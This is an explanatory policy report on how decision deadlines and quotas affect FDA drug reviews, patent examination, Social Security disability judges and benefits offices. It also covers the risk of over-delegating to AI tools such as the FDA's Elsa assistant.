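# Decision deadlines and over-delegation to AI in benefits and health administration

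## What a decision deadline does to an office that decides cases

A decision deadline limits how long an institution may take to decide a case. A statute, regulation, contract or court order may impose it. State agencies face these deadlines when people apply for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Private insurers face them when a doctor requests approval for a treatment, and drug regulators face them when a company applies to sell a medicine.

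Many of these institutions have more cases than their staff can comfortably handle, and some now use artificial intelligence to sort cases, draft decisions or make them. In those conditions, a deadline might make decisions worse. It might also lead to over-delegation, which means giving an automated system more say over decisions than its accuracy and the human checking behind it justify. How likely that is depends a good deal on how the deadline works.

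### The parts of a deadline

Congress rarely sets time limits for individual cases, according to Graboyes and Selin's *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* (2023), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure. The exceptions include a 120-day limit for discrimination cases at the board that hears federal employees' appeals and a 90-day limit for certain Medicare appeals. Otherwise, agencies mostly have a general duty to decide within a "reasonable time". After finding substantial non-compliance with every statutory limit it studied, ACUS advised Congress in *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978) to let agencies set their own limits in most cases.

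Agencies met nearly 80% of court-ordered deadlines and about half of statutory ones, according to a study that the R Street Institute described in *Study: Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines half the time*. This may be partly because judges pick dates that agencies have told them they can meet. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines speed agencies up modestly. Both findings are about rulemaking, the writing of general regulations, which usually takes a year or more, so they are weak evidence about an office that receives hundreds of claims every day.

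The rules for when the clock starts and pauses matter as much as the number of days. For employer benefit plans, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Claims procedure* allows 72 hours for an urgent health claim, 15 days for a request made before treatment, 30 days for a denial after treatment and 45 days for a denial of disability benefits. The clock starts when the claim is filed, even if documents are missing. If the plan extends a non-urgent deadline because the claimant left something out, the clock pauses until the claimant replies. Disability claims can also get two extensions of 30 days each, so 45 days can become 105, not counting pauses.

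Medicaid agencies have 90 days to decide applications based on disability and 45 days to decide all others. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timely determination of eligibility*, that period runs from the application to the notice of the decision. An agency may take longer in unusual circumstances, such as an emergency or a doctor who fails to send records, but it must write the reason in the applicant's file.

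The expiry default is what the law provides when the deadline passes without a decision. It may be approval (deemed approval), denial, a right to appeal, or nothing. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition by federal agency as prerequisite; evidence*, a person with an injury claim against the United States may treat six months of silence as a final denial and go to court. The Medicaid rule forbids agencies to deny an application because the decision is late, but it does not provide automatic approval. The default changes what a hurried office has reason to do. Under deemed approval, missing the deadline costs money, so the office has a reason to stop the clock with a quick denial. If nothing happens at expiry, the easiest response to an awkward case may be to leave it alone.

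Some statutes also penalise the agency itself for missing a deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) covers these penalties, known as hammer provisions. One, in a 1990 food-labelling law, would make the agency's proposed rules binding if it missed the date. Hammers do make agencies act, but one case study found that they also led to neglect of other duties, a rushed treatment of scientific questions and "delegation of decisions to lower-level staff". That was one episode in rulemaking, and the delegation was to people, but it resembles what critics of automated decisions fear.

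Deadlines are easy to confuse with timeliness standards and production quotas. A timeliness standard requires an office to decide a stated share of its cases within a stated time, such as 80% within 45 days. A production quota is the number of decisions an adjudicator is expected to issue in a given period. An adjudicator is anyone who decides individual cases, such as a judge, claims examiner or clinical reviewer. Official usage varies, and the Medicaid rule calls its time limits for each applicant "timeliness standards", although they are deadlines in the ordinary sense.

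The three create different pressures. A deadline covers every case, including the hardest. An office under an 80% standard can let the hardest fifth run late, and finishing a case after day 45 does not improve the office's score. A quota applies to the adjudicator however long the claimant has waited, and being assigned a complicated file makes the quota harder to meet. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) treats goals for an organisation separately from measures for individual employees, and advises agencies that use individual measures to make sure those measures do not push adjudicators towards particular outcomes.

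A backlog consists of the cases still undecided after the deadline or target has passed. Agencies count it differently. Graboyes and Selin report that the office that handles veterans' benefits includes claims older than 125 days. Many news stories use the word for every pending case.

### Why deadlines exist

Some of these decisions take a long time, and some people die while waiting for them. In *Social Security Disability* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 109,725 people who died between fiscal years 2008 and 2019 while appealing a denial of disability benefits. That was 1.2% of those who appealed. About 48,000 went bankrupt while waiting between 2014 and 2019. GAO warned that the deaths and bankruptcies may have been unrelated to the claimed disability. A longer wait also leaves more time in which to die, so the figures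 don't establish what the delay caused.

*Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) provides better causal evidence on the effects of delay. Disability applicants are assigned to examiners at random, and some examiners are slower than others, so otherwise similar people wait different lengths of time. An extra 2.1 months of initial processing lowered applicants' long-run annual earnings by $178, or 5.1%. The dollar figure is small because most applicants earn little afterwards. The effect was concentrated among people who won benefits at the first attempt, which suggests that time out of work does lasting damage even to applicants who are approved.

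Autor and colleagues also found that applicants who were denied at the first stage spent, on average, more than 15 months appealing. Faster decisions can therefore make applicants wait longer, because a wrong denial issued two months early can lead to more than a year of appeals.

Waits for disability decisions are still long. The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* gives averages of 226 days for an initial decision, 241 for a reconsideration and 284 for a hearing. An average wait at all three stages would total 751 days. But the agency told the Washington Examiner that outstanding claims had fallen from 1.27 million to 830,000 in 20 months (*Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, 2026).

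Legislators also have a less charitable motive for setting deadlines. They cannot dictate in advance what an agency will decide, but they can use a deadline to control when it acts and which work it puts first. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, a law journal article, makes this point about Congress.

### The workload constraint

Let N be the number of cases that arrive each day, a the share that the office decides without a person, t the minutes of human review that each remaining case gets, and C the reviewer minutes available in a day. The office keeps up only if

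N(1 − a)t ≤ C

An office with 20 reviewers who each have 420 minutes a day for casework has 8,400 minutes of review time a day (C). If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviewers can decide 560 cases a day. To keep up with 600 cases a day without shortening reviews, the office must let software decide about 7% of them (a). At 900 cases a day, that share rises to about 38%. If reviewers decide all 900 cases themselves, the time per review (t) must fall to 9.3 minutes.

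The office could instead hire enough staff to reach the 33 reviewers it needs for 900 cases at 15 minutes each. It could also let cases wait, but the backlog would grow by 340 cases a day, which an enforced deadline rules out. If the budget rules out hiring, the office can change only a and t. This is the whole mechanism by which a deadline could push an office towards automation or less thorough review.

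The effect of a deadline therefore depends partly on the office's budget, and a deadline is harmless where C is large enough. When Martin O'Malley, then the Social Security commissioner, explained his agency's delays to senators, he pointed to staffing that Congress had cut to nearly 50-year lows, according to ThinkAdvisor's *30000 people died waiting on social security disability decisions in 2023* (2024).

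How large C must be depends on the length of the deadline, because cases do not arrive evenly. Suppose that over 60 working days the office gets 900 cases a day for the first ten days and 540 a day for the other fifty. The average is 600. If reviewers spend 15 minutes on every case and take the oldest first, the number of reviewers needed is:

| Latest permitted decision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
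| Same working day | 33 |
| Next working day | 30 |
| Three working days later | 25 |
| Five working days later | 22 |

The average load requires 22 reviewers, so extending the deadline beyond five days would not reduce staffing further in this example. A longer surge would need a longer deadline to spread out the work. With a same-day deadline, the office needs 33 reviewers to handle the peak, but they would have work for only 58% of their time during the fifty quieter days. Few managers could justify paying for that much idle time. Software that can handle the peak and costs little when idle therefore looks attractive, even to a manager who would rather have people decide.

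Before the COVID-19 pandemic, American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time. When applications jumped in 2020, the rate fell below 60%, as Martin, Surani and colleagues note in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (2024). In 1978, the Administrative Conference of the United States had already urged Congress to accept a sudden rise in caseload as a justification for missing a statutory deadline.

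### Degrees of delegation

Software can retrieve the records relevant to a claim, flag cases or facts for attention, draft the text of a decision, or recommend an outcome for an adjudicator to accept or reject. At the extreme, it can decide the claim itself.

In the formula, software that decides raises a. The other uses lower t, with or without a loss of human judgement. Suppose reviewers spend six of the 15 minutes looking for documents. If software finds the documents instead, t falls to nine minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 900 cases, and each case gets as much human judgement as before. But t would also fall to nine minutes, and the office's statistics would look the same, if reviewers saw a recommendation on the screen and stopped reading the file.

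A tool's label can also mislead. Martin and colleagues rank possible uses of such tools in unemployment insurance by their probable influence on the outcome, from basic process automation to fully automatic decisions. They place flagging a claim as fraudulent, without further investigation, just below a preliminary decision on the merits. A flag that stops someone's payments has nearly the same effect as a decision. They argue that scrutiny should rise with the system's autonomy, and they object to rules that would treat text recognition like automatic denial. ACUS says agencies should automate routine tasks that require little discretion, such as opening case files, removing duplicate records and assigning cases to staff.

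Two failures can turn modest delegation to AI into much greater delegation. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. This is a fault in judgement and can affect even reviewers who have plenty of time. The second is nominal review, in which a person's sign-off meets the formal requirement but is too brief to catch errors. This can result simply from having too little time per case. At two minutes a case, 20 reviewers can sign 4,200 decisions a day, and the records will show that a person decided each one.

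### Three links, and the rival explanations

The claim that deadlines cause over-delegation consists of three separate links:

1. Time pressure lowers the quality of human decisions.
2. Time pressure leads institutions to adopt automation.
3. Time pressure makes reviewers defer to the automation.

Each claim could be true without the others. Hurried adjudicators could make more mistakes in an office that has no software. An institution that automates under pressure could make better decisions as a result, since people often decide cases badly. Martin and colleagues report that in 2022, nearly half of denials in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, involved a wrong decision by a person or a failure to give proper notice. And reviewers might defer to software just as readily when they have plenty of time, in which case longer deadlines would not help.

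The link from pressure to AI adoption is the hardest to establish because institutions have other reasons to automate. ACUS describes agencies under pressure to clear backlogs and policymakers who increasingly look to AI to streamline slow or error-prone work, but it doesn't establish whether one causes the other.

Cost-cutting is the most obvious alternative to deadlines as an explanation for over-delegation to AI. *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) recommends technology partly because it can reduce costs and raise productivity, which would appeal even to an agency with no deadline. Fraud control is another explanation. A deadline for paying claims does not explain Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which falsely accused thousands of people, some of whom reported facing fines of up to $100,000. Vendor incentives are a third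 explanation. A company that sells decision software earns more when its customers use it for more decisions, so it may promote wider use whether or not they are short of time.

These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions. If deadlines drive adoption, automation should be heaviest where the time limit is short and the caseload uneven, and it should ease when the limit lengthens or staff numbers grow. If cost-cutting drives it, slow programmes should automate too, and there should be fewer reviewers afterwards. If the motive is to reduce fraud, automation should appear in tools that stop or recover payments. If vendors drive adoption, it should follow contracts and sales campaigns more closely than caseloads. In practice the motives mix. For example, an agency may cut its staff to save money, find that it can no longer meet its deadline, and buy software to meet it.

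## Drug reviewers and patent examiners working to a clock

It is hard to tell whether hurried officials decide badly, because in most offices nobody learns later which decisions were wrong. Drug regulation is a partial exception, since if reviewers miss a danger in a new medicine, injuries may show up once patients start taking it. Patent offices are useful to study for a different reason, which is that managers fix the hours an examiner gets for each application, and those hours change on a known date. Research on both is directly relevant to the first link, that time pressure lowers the quality of human decisions.

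### The user-fee deadline

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing applications to sell new drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would decide faster. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes a review clock that starts when the company submits its application. The FDA has six months for a "priority" drug, which treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or clearly improves on existing therapies. For other drugs it had 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997.

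Reviewers have to finish nine out of ten applications on time, so this is strictly a timeliness standard. As with any such standard, the FDA has less reason to hurry a review that is already late. No law forces the agency to meet the standard, but Congress considers its record when renewing the fees, which paid for about half of the $680 million cost of new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*. The act also paid for more staff, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 people in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. This makes it a milder test of time pressure than a benefits office with a frozen budget would be.

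Review deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, the approval rate was eight times higher in month six than in month four. By month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Earlier drugs show no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came at month 12 when the limit was 12 months and moved to month 10 when the limit was cut to 10 months. It is hard to think of a cause for that shift other than the limit.

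### Safety problems after near-deadline approvals

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government, first reported with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. They followed 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, including 97 approved in the last two months before the deadline. According to KFF Health News, 14% of those 97 later had severe safety problems, against 3% of the other 216. The 97 drugs were more than four times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons or to need a new black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label. Those percentages come to about 14 drugs in one group and seven in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result a lot.

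FDA officials Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple challenged the finding in the same journal that year. In 2012, Carpenter and different co-authors examined a longer run of approvals. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, they found that approval in the last two months multiplied the odds of a new black-box warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. Safety alerts were also more common. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 32.

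Difficult drugs might take longer to review and cause more trouble no matter when the FDA approved them. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching near-deadline drugs to others with similar recorded characteristics, and by comparing them with drugs approved at the same point in the review before 1992, when there was no deadline. The pattern held both times. They acknowledge that matching can't rule out unrecorded differences.

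The FDA's own researchers, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), then looked again using an internal database. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, they examined 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009, following them until July 2016. They found no association between the timing of approval and boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Priority drugs were about three and a half times as likely to get a later boxed warning. This isn't necessarily evidence against short reviews because, as the researchers pointed out in remarks quoted by Mezher (2017) in *FDA Officials*, these drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept more risk.

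Downing, Shah and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about deadlines the same year in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a study of 222 products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near the deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The two studies measured different things. Schick and colleagues looked at whether a drug was ever withdrawn or given a new boxed warning, and only 11 of their drugs had been withdrawn, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Downing and colleagues also included biological products and safety communications, which gave them 123 events.

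There is little doubt that approvals bunch together. The safety difference is probably real but not settled, and 1.9 is a more reliable estimate of its size than 6.92, which depends on a few withdrawals. Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. A short review is therefore not dangerous in itself, probably because the clearest applications finish early. Any danger would come from cutting short a review that needed more time.

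Decisions made near the deadline may do harm even if the scheme as a whole does not. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, a working paper with FDA co-authors, reports no significant difference in black-box warnings between drugs from before and after the user-fee act. The act brought in reviewers as well as time limits, and the added reviewers may have offset the harm from the time limits.

### What gets rushed

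Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors were concerned about a "rush to finalize drug labels". Drugs reviewed under the deadline were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. The evidence that this was especially true of near-deadline drugs is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of two models.

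Regulators also rush when no law sets a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that 18.64% of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea come in December, more than double the average for other months. They knew of no country that formally judges its regulator on output at the end of the year. Approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The researchers attribute these increases to officials wanting to finish pending work before holidays and the end of the year.

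Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects. The American estimate is significant only at the 10% level with the fullest set of controls, but the European estimate is firmer. The American result also held after controlling for market size, a check on whether more people simply take these drugs. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that companies were timing risky applications to fall due in December. Drugs approved in December had even more adverse effects in years when an unusually large share of approvals came that month. Abolishing a legal deadline would therefore not end rushing, and anyone measuring a deadline's effect has to allow for the pressure officials put on themselves.

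Cohen and colleagues had no measure of the benefits to patients, and they note that some haste might do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious. They explain that a rushed reviewer might approve a drug, even though rejecting it would be just as quick, because the public sees approvals at once while side effects take years to appear, and because companies and patient groups protest against rejections.

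Drugs can sometimes be developed faster without becoming less safe. The FDA's breakthrough therapy designation, which began in 2012, gives developers of promising drugs for serious conditions extensive guidance from senior regulators. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, summarises research finding that the designation shortened late-stage clinical development by 23% and that the drugs proved as safe after approval as comparable ones. Companies saved that time before they submitted an application, so the result doesn't contradict Carpenter's. Regulators also put more work into each drug to speed it up, whereas a deadline on its own only limits how long they may take.

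### Patent examiners after promotion

A patent examiner searches earlier inventions and publications, known as prior art, to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to a summary by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, two law professors who have studied the US patent office. The time allowance works as a production quota. It shrinks by 10 to 15% with each promotion, and examiners at the top pay grade get about half as long as those at the bottom.

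In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), Frakes and Wasserman used the promotions as a natural experiment, comparing each examiner's work before and after successive promotions. As their allotted hours fell, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The data covered 1.4 million applications, and the grant rate was 29% higher for examiners at grade 14 than for those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. These figures come from IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), which is hostile to the professors' premise.

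Experience is the main rival explanation. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already shown that experienced examiners grant more patents. Their results suggested that this was not only because of who stays in the job, as a discussant of the Frakes and Wasserman paper noted on the patent-law blog Written Description (2014). Following the same examiners over time controls for differences between those who stay and those who leave, but not for learning. However, learning should be gradual, while a promotion cuts the hours allowed per application all at once, so a change at promotion suggests that reduced time is the cause. Promotion may also bring more independence, and its effect is harder to separate from that of reduced time.

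Money is another possible reason for granting too many patents. Wasserman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination. The office makes up the difference largely with fees it collects only if it grants the patent. But that incentive affects the whole office, so it can't easily explain why the same examiner grants more after a promotion. In The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, Frakes and Wasserman proposed giving examiners more time, ending the financial incentive and limiting repeat applications.

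A rise in grants does not by itself prove that the extra patents are invalid, because examiners with more time might be refusing good applications. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually get the answer right, so they treat departures from those examiners' decisions as mistakes. That seems reasonable for a task that is mostly searching, since an examiner who stops early can miss the one document that would have ruled the patent out.

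### What carries over to benefit claims

Time pressure probably reduces scrutiny in benefits offices too, because a disability examiner with less time can read fewer medical records, just as a patent examiner can look at less prior art. But the resulting mistakes may not favor applicants as they tend to in patent offices. Patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, and the examiner has to find and explain a reason for refusing it, so an examiner who runs out of time tends to grant the patent.

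Someone claiming disability benefits generally has to prove the claim. If a hurried examiner doesn't track down a missing hospital record, the file may not show a disability that the person really has. Less time would then lead to more wrongful denials. But if a denial takes longer to write than an approval, time pressure might also encourage approvals. Research on the caseloads of Social Security judges is more relevant here than research on patents.

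Mistakes are also harder to see in benefits offices than in drug review or patent examination. Doctors report side effects, and a competitor may challenge a bad patent in court. But when a claimant gives up after a wrongful denial, the error doesn't show up in the accuracy figures unless somebody rereads the file, so an office's decisions could get faster and worse for years before anyone noticed.

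The size of the patent effect does not transfer directly to claims review either, because claims reviewers have far less time per case to begin with. The proportions are similar, since the overloaded claims reviewers in the earlier example lost 38% of their time per case and the top patent grade has about 50% less time than the bottom one. But a patent examiner who loses a third of 19 hours still has more than 12 hours left, while a claims reviewer who loses a third of 15 minutes may have to skip a whole document.

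### Elsa and the voucher reviews

The FDA has also become a test of the second link, that time pressure leads institutions to adopt automation. On 2 June 2025 its commissioner, Martin Makary, announced an AI assistant called Elsa, almost a month ahead of schedule, according to *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols (the plans for human trials), shorten scientific evaluations and identify priorities for inspection. Makary had set an "aggressive timeline" to introduce AI across the agency by 30 June, according to AJMC (2025), and this was the only fixed date in the announcement.

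Some staff told Al-Faruque that Elsa was accurate and helped with daily tasks, while others said it could give wrong answers. The president of a union chapter covering 9,000 FDA workers told Law360 that Elsa was not yet in wide use, that many employees had only just begun training, and that nobody had told them whether they would have to use it.

The complaints in July were more serious. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reported that three employees had told CNN that Elsa invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." A reviewer who has to find and read every study Elsa cites loses much of the time it saved. If the reviewer skips the check to meet a target, an invented study could end up in a drug review.

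The health department replied that CNN had relied on disgruntled former employees and on people who had never used the current version. But Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, conceded to CNN that Elsa "could potentially hallucinate", according to Futurism. A month earlier, FDA officials had told a conference that Elsa could not hallucinate when working from a document library, according to *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025), published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist, disagreed in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, saying that such models can still make things up when they summarise documents. The FDA says human reviewers verify the citations, but this helps only if they have time. None of these accounts gives an error rate, so they show that Elsa made mistakes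 but give little indication of how often.

Version 4.0 of Elsa, released in 2026, lets staff build whole workflows and produce charts. The FDA said that it does not train Elsa on companies' data and that the software searches an updated store of web pages without connecting to the internet. The law firm Hogan Lovells nevertheless considered it unclear how far Elsa might invent citations or misstate findings. Staff can delegate retrieval, summarising and drafting to Elsa, but the FDA has not described it as approving or rejecting drugs.

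Makary also introduced the Commissioner's National Priority Review Voucher, which is meant to speed up reviews of drugs for conditions such as childhood cancer and rare diseases. Medical Economics presents the voucher and Elsa as part of the same push to get treatments to patients faster. Comparing voucher drugs with comparable drugs on the ordinary schedule would be a good test of the second link. If time limits drive the use of AI, reviewers should rely more on Elsa for the voucher drugs.

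Officials' statements about Elsa mentioned faster reviews and efficiency. They did not give the user-fee deadlines as the reason for using AI, or say that reviewers would miss them without it. The agency also wanted AI to help choose factories to inspect and look for side effects in drugs already on sale. Neither task has an application deadline, which is further evidence that the deadlines were not the main cause.

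Staffing may have mattered more. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical article, reports that the FDA cut about 3,500 jobs in April 2025, more than one in six employees, and warns of longer drug reviews. With the deadline unchanged, the cuts would leave less time for each application. But Makary did not present Elsa as a replacement for those workers, and a government that wanted a smaller agency would have had reason to automate anyway.

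### AI search at the patent office

In October 2025 the patent office began a pilot that uses AI to search the prior art, the part of examination that suffers when time is short. The software searches before an examiner takes up a new application, and the applicant gets the results and can amend or drop the application. In a notice quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner, the office said it expected the searches to "improve examination quality and efficiency".

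The pilot was small and looked like an experiment. The office planned to accept at least 3,200 applications, with 400 or more from each of its technology centres (USPTO, 2026). It did not concentrate them where applicants were waiting longest. In April 2026 it extended the pilot to June, saying it needed more information to judge whether the searches worked, and waived the fee (Borella, 2026). The pilot has since closed to new applicants.

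Pressure from the caseload is still easy to see. *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners* (Will, 2026) reports that the office had nearly 774,000 unexamined applications when it sought the tool in May 2026. The tool was supposed to make searches more complete as well as more efficient. Officials did not cite a legal time limit in either case, and the office itself sets examiners' hourly allowances.

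The effect of AI search on patent quality will depend on that allowance. Suppose the software saves an examiner three of the 19 hours. If the allowance stays at 19, the examiner can spend those three hours reading what the software found or looking for what it missed. If managers cut the allowance to 16, the office can process more applications, but the examiner has no more time than before to notice errors in the search.

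## Social Security judges and annual decision quotas

Judges who hear Social Security disability appeals have no legal deadline for deciding a case, and the Supreme Court has refused to impose one. But they do have a quota. Since 2007 the Social Security Administration has expected each judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year. Judges' caseloads sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the cases, so researchers can compare how busy and less busy judges decide similar claims.

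### From application to hearing

A claimant applies online, by phone, by post or at a local office. Local office staff check non-medical requirements such as work history, then send the file to a state agency. An examiner there, usually working with a medical consultant, collects the medical evidence and decides whether the claimant is disabled.

*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the test's five steps. People doing substantial paid work fail, as do those whose impairment is not severe or will not last long enough. People with one of roughly 200 listed impairments, at the listed severity, qualify. Everyone else qualifies only if they can do neither their past work nor any other work that exists in significant numbers.

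A claimant who is denied can ask a different examiner to reconsider and, if denied again, can request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge reviews the claim from scratch, accepts new evidence, and may question the claimant and medical or vocational experts. A successful claimant typically receives about $270,000 in benefits over a lifetime, plus Medicare coverage. A claimant who loses at the hearing can appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal court.

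After a hearing, the judge usually sends instructions to a decision writer, generally a lawyer or paralegal, who drafts the decision for the judge to edit and sign. Judges are agency employees, but federal law protects their independence. The agency may not give them formal performance appraisals, and it can remove a judge only if an independent board finds good cause.

### Where the number came from

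The agency's chief judge set the quota in an October 2007 memo, as one of 38 measures meant to eliminate the hearing backlog. The memo asked for "legally sufficient" decisions, meaning ones that would stand up to legal scrutiny. Dismissals, such as those made when a claimant fails to appear, count towards the total. Judges had once decided far fewer cases, averaging 114 each in 1969 and 288 in 1976, according to House testimony reposted as InsuranceNewsNet's *House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Social Security Hearing*.

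In a 2021 review, GAO examined how the agency had arrived at 500. Officials said that they had consulted some regional managers and looked at past output, and that most judges were already issuing at least 500 decisions a year. They had no record of which data they had used. GAO found that only 34% of judges had reached 500 in 2005, 41% in 2006 and 43% in 2007. Those figures understate full-time judges' output because they include judges who worked only part of the year, but GAO still concluded that a sizeable number of full-time judges had fallen short.

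The agency had not formally studied how long a case takes. A judge who worked 40 hours a week all year, without holidays, would have 4.2 hours for each of 500 cases, or three hours for each of 700. That time has to cover preparation, the hearing, instructions to the writer and editing. The quota stayed the same while the average file grew more than fivefold, from 166 pages in 2008 to 940 in 2020. If the judge spent the full 4.2 hours reading, that would allow 90 seconds a page in 2008 and 16 seconds in 2020. In practice, judges have more time than this for some files, because dismissals are quick and many pages are duplicates.

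The agency later added targets for the steps leading to a decision. Judges had to schedule an average of 50 hearings a month, a requirement the agency fully applied from April 2017. A file became "seriously delinquent" after 30 days in a judge's review or ten days awaiting a signature. Judges who missed these targets could lose permission to work from home.

GAO found that the three federal agencies with the next largest numbers of such judges did not set quotas for individuals. Medicare judges generally had a 90-day statutory deadline, while the veterans' board and the Labor Department set goals for the whole organisation or for districts. Labor officials said individual quotas would be unrealistic because their cases vary so much.

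### What the judges told GAO

GAO surveyed all 58 non-management judges in six hearing offices, and 54 replied. Forty-seven said the Social Security Administration put too much emphasis on productivity, and the same number said the quota was too high. In eight of 13 discussion groups, judges said the pressure could harm the quality of their decisions, and one judge felt forced to "cut corners".

The survey is good evidence that judges in those offices felt pressured, but weaker evidence that their decisions got worse. GAO did not check the decisions, and it warned that the six offices do not represent the whole country. The judges also have an interest in a lower quota. They were less critical of the agency's emphasis on quality, which 34 of the 54 said was about right and 17 said was too little.

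Under this pressure, 38 of the 54 judges had worked unpaid hours or given up leave in the previous year. Such overtime can protect claimants from an excessive quota, at least for a while. It also means that dividing office hours by cases understates the attention each case gets.

Formal punishment was uncommon. Between 2008 and 2020 the agency reprimanded 48 judges over productivity and removed two of them. Most discussion groups regarded losing telework as the main penalty. The share of full-time judges who reached 500 decisions ranged from 81% in 2019 to 18% in 2020, when the pandemic closed hearing offices. The agency attributed the high pre-pandemic figures partly to closer oversight and partly to almost 700 new decision writers.

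The agency has a reasonable case for expecting high output. More than a million people were waiting for hearings in 2016, and a judge who decides 300 cases when colleagues decide 500 leaves another 200 claimants in the queue. The agency tells applicants for judge positions to expect a high volume of work. Its guidance also says that judges must not grant or deny a claim simply to meet the quota. By 2019 the queue had fallen to about 575,000. Judges' total output had risen 22% since 2016, but requests for hearings had fallen 28%, so the quota can explain only part of the shorter queue.

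GAO recommended that the agency set up a documented process for regularly reviewing the quota and find out whether the quota was reasonable, for instance by asking judges. The agency generally agreed. By August 2024, according to GAO's update, officials had essentially rejected the premise of the first recommendation and said that 500 to 700 decisions a year was reasonable. They also said that most judges had missed the quota in recent years because there were too few cases to schedule, and that the agency was not holding them to it.

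GAO counts the second recommendation as carried out, although the annual quota has not changed. A union contract that took effect in October 2022 ended the link between scheduling and telework. Under another agreement, the agency needed a judge's consent to schedule more than a certain number of potentially complex cases, such as those with very large files, for that judge in one day. This limit may improve quality more than a lower annual quota would, because it allows for the cases that need the most time.

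### The union's lawsuit

The judges' union and three judges had already challenged the quota in court. They argued that it interfered with the independence the Administrative Procedure Act gives judges. The agency called the number a goal, but the union said the agency enforced it through discipline.

The union argued that rushed judges err toward granting benefits. A denial has to survive an appeal, but nobody appeals to a court against an award, so a judge can justify an award briefly. The union concluded that judges who are short of time will grant some claims they would have denied after more careful study.

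In January 2015 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the union in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (Posner, 2015). The court treated a higher quota as a change in working conditions. Complaints about working conditions fall under the Civil Service Reform Act, which does not forbid raising a quota. The union would have had a case under the Administrative Procedure Act if the agency had set the quota in order to get more awards. But the union did not allege this, and the agency was under pressure to spend less on benefits. The agency's aim was speed, and the Administrative Procedure Act gives no remedy if more awards are an unintended side effect.

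The court did not find the quota harmless. Posner accepted that, beyond some point, a higher quota makes people spend less time on each task, and compared the judges to workers deboning chickens on a faster conveyor belt. He also suggested that if the agency cut all hearings to 15 minutes for efficiency, the loss of quality might raise a serious constitutional question. Judge Kenneth Ripple agreed with the result but not with a test based on the agency's motives, because well-meaning managers can also seriously damage judging.

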